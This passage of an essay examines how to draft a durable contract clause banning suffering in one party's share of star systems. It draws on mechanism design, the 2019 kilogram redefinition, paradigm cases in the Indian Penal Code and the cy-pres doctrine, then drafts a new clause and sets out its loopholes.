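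A party can lie about its payoff, but a simplified example shows how a contract might deal with this. Suppose B may one day invent something that would raise its own payoff by 8 units and lower A's by either 4 or 12. Both parties will know which, but the enforcer won't. A and B agree that B may use the invention only if A's loss is 4, so A is tempted to claim a loss of 12 every time.

The contract therefore lets B challenge A's claim. If B does, A pays a fine of 20 and then either lets B use the invention in return for 8 units or keeps the invention banned.

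- **If the true cost is 4,** A does better by taking the 8 units. That choice exposes the lie, and B receives the fine.
- **If the true cost is 12,** A does better by keeping the ban. B then has to pay 20 as well, and both fines go to an outsider.

B gains from challenging a claim only when it is false, so A has no reason to make a false one. Nobody needed to know in advance what the invention would be.

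This depends on strong assumptions. Both parties must know A's true cost and reason correctly about every step. They must also stick to the contract, although after a mistaken challenge both would rather cancel the fines than pay an outsider. Maskin and Tirole show that their result holds very generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they can't, it still holds provided they are risk averse.

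The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which the parties can't rule out renegotiation. The more goods that might turn out to be the right one to trade, the less a contract helps the parties. In a complex enough world, they do hardly better than with no contract.

A and B could meet the renegotiation condition better than two companies could, because they could build an enforcer that refuses to release them. But they would find it much harder to forecast payoffs. A can't estimate how much it will mind a state it has no concept of, and B can't easily check A's reports of its moral objections. The contract would also count the machines' suffering only to the extent that A minds it.

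### Changing a definition but not what it covers

From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over the following century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms. Under that definition, the cylinder's mass could not have changed. In May 2019 measurement authorities replaced the definition with one that fixes the value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics that laboratories can use to measure mass.

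In 2019 the kilogram was redefined in terms of the Planck constant, and metrologists took care that anything that had weighed a kilogram would still weigh one. Before agreeing to the change, they wanted at least three independent experiments to measure the constant to within 50 parts in a billion, and at least one to within 20. The results also had to agree with one another. For a kilogram, 20 parts in a billion is 20 micrograms. When the new definition took effect, the metal cylinder that had defined the old kilogram still had a mass of one kilogram to within about 10 micrograms.

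Signatories could copy this procedure for some terms by agreeing on a tolerance first, then comparing the old and new definitions while both were still in use. It would suit a term such as "temperature", which is close to a natural latent. It would work less well for "suffering", partly because no instrument measures it, and partly because two definitions could agree about every person and animal ever observed and still disagree about B's machines. The physicists only had to preserve the results of existing measurements, whereas A and B are arguing about something new.

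### Examples, interpreters and fallbacks

Drafters can attach *paradigm cases* to a term, which are clear examples that any reading of it has to respect. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 used such examples throughout. In one, a man who cuts down a neighbour's tree, meaning to take it dishonestly, commits theft as soon as he has severed it from the ground. These examples made the code easier to apply, but they didn't help with electricity, because the code defined theft as moving movable property. In 1910 legislators had to provide separately that taking electricity dishonestly counts as theft.

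The most useful examples separate features that normally go together. For "suffering", one example of a paralysed patient whose pain doesn't show is more useful than many descriptions of people screaming.

An agreement can also name an interpreter, such as a court, an AI system or the signatories' preserved minds. It should then specify what happens if that interpreter ceases to exist. Many treaties signed between the world wars sent disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which closed in 1946. The statute of the International Court of Justice redirects those clauses to the new court for states that have accepted the statute. Without that provision, many of the clauses would have had no court to send disputes to.

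When the purpose of a charitable gift fails, the *cy-près* rule, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", allows a court to apply the gift to the nearest workable purpose. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The United States had abolished slavery by the time a Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, so the court directed the money towards educating freed people in the South and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

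Courts have usually required evidence that the donor had a broader charitable aim. Without that evidence, the gift fails and the money normally goes back to the donor's estate. Courts also don't treat a better use of the money as a sufficient reason to change its purpose. When a bequest for one wealthy Californian county grew from about $10 million to several hundred million, its trustee asked to spend some of it in poorer places nearby, and a court refused in 1986.

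If "suffering" turned out to refer to nothing, A and B would probably disagree about the nearest purpose. Returning the gift may be a better model for them, since each could recover what it had given.

### A new clause for A and B

The original clause said only that nobody may create suffering in B's share. A longer version could combine several of these techniques:

1. Nobody may make or keep in B's share anything that suffers, whatever it is made of and however it came to exist.
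2. A thing suffers if it is in a state that feels bad to it. The annexed examples include a paralysed patient in pain and exclude an actor who pretends to be in pain.
3. Before building a new kind of machine that might suffer, B must get a ruling from a panel that both parties have accepted. The annex says how to replace the panel.
4. If the panel can't tell whether the machine would suffer, B must take precautions in proportion to the risk and pay for them. If the panel finds that there is no fact to discover, A and B share the cost.
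5. If nothing fits paragraph 2, the ban applies to whatever best explains the annexed examples. If the panel can find no such thing, B returns the star systems that A gave up for the ban.

The clause's first paragraph takes its broad wording from the Biological Weapons Convention but omits the convention's purpose test. B can no longer argue that the signatories were thinking only of people and animals. The clause also settles who must act and who pays while nobody knows whether the machines feel anything.

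B might refuse to sign it, or might demand more star systems in return. With clearer drafting, the parties argue about what the ban covers before signing, when they can still walk away. This is fairer but could leave them with no agreement.

Even if both sign, B could sell plans for suffering machines to someone outside its share without breaking the agreement, because nobody would have made or kept such a machine within B's share. A could ask for a ban on plans too, but that ban might also cover research doctors need to treat pain. Suffering might also arise in a network of machines the panel had approved one by one. Paragraph 1 would forbid the network, but paragraph 3 would not require anyone to check it, because B would have connected old machines rather than built a new kind.

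B could also design workers that enjoy being damaged and humiliated. Nothing would feel bad to them, so B would be keeping its promise, but A might find these factories worse than the ones it wanted to prevent.
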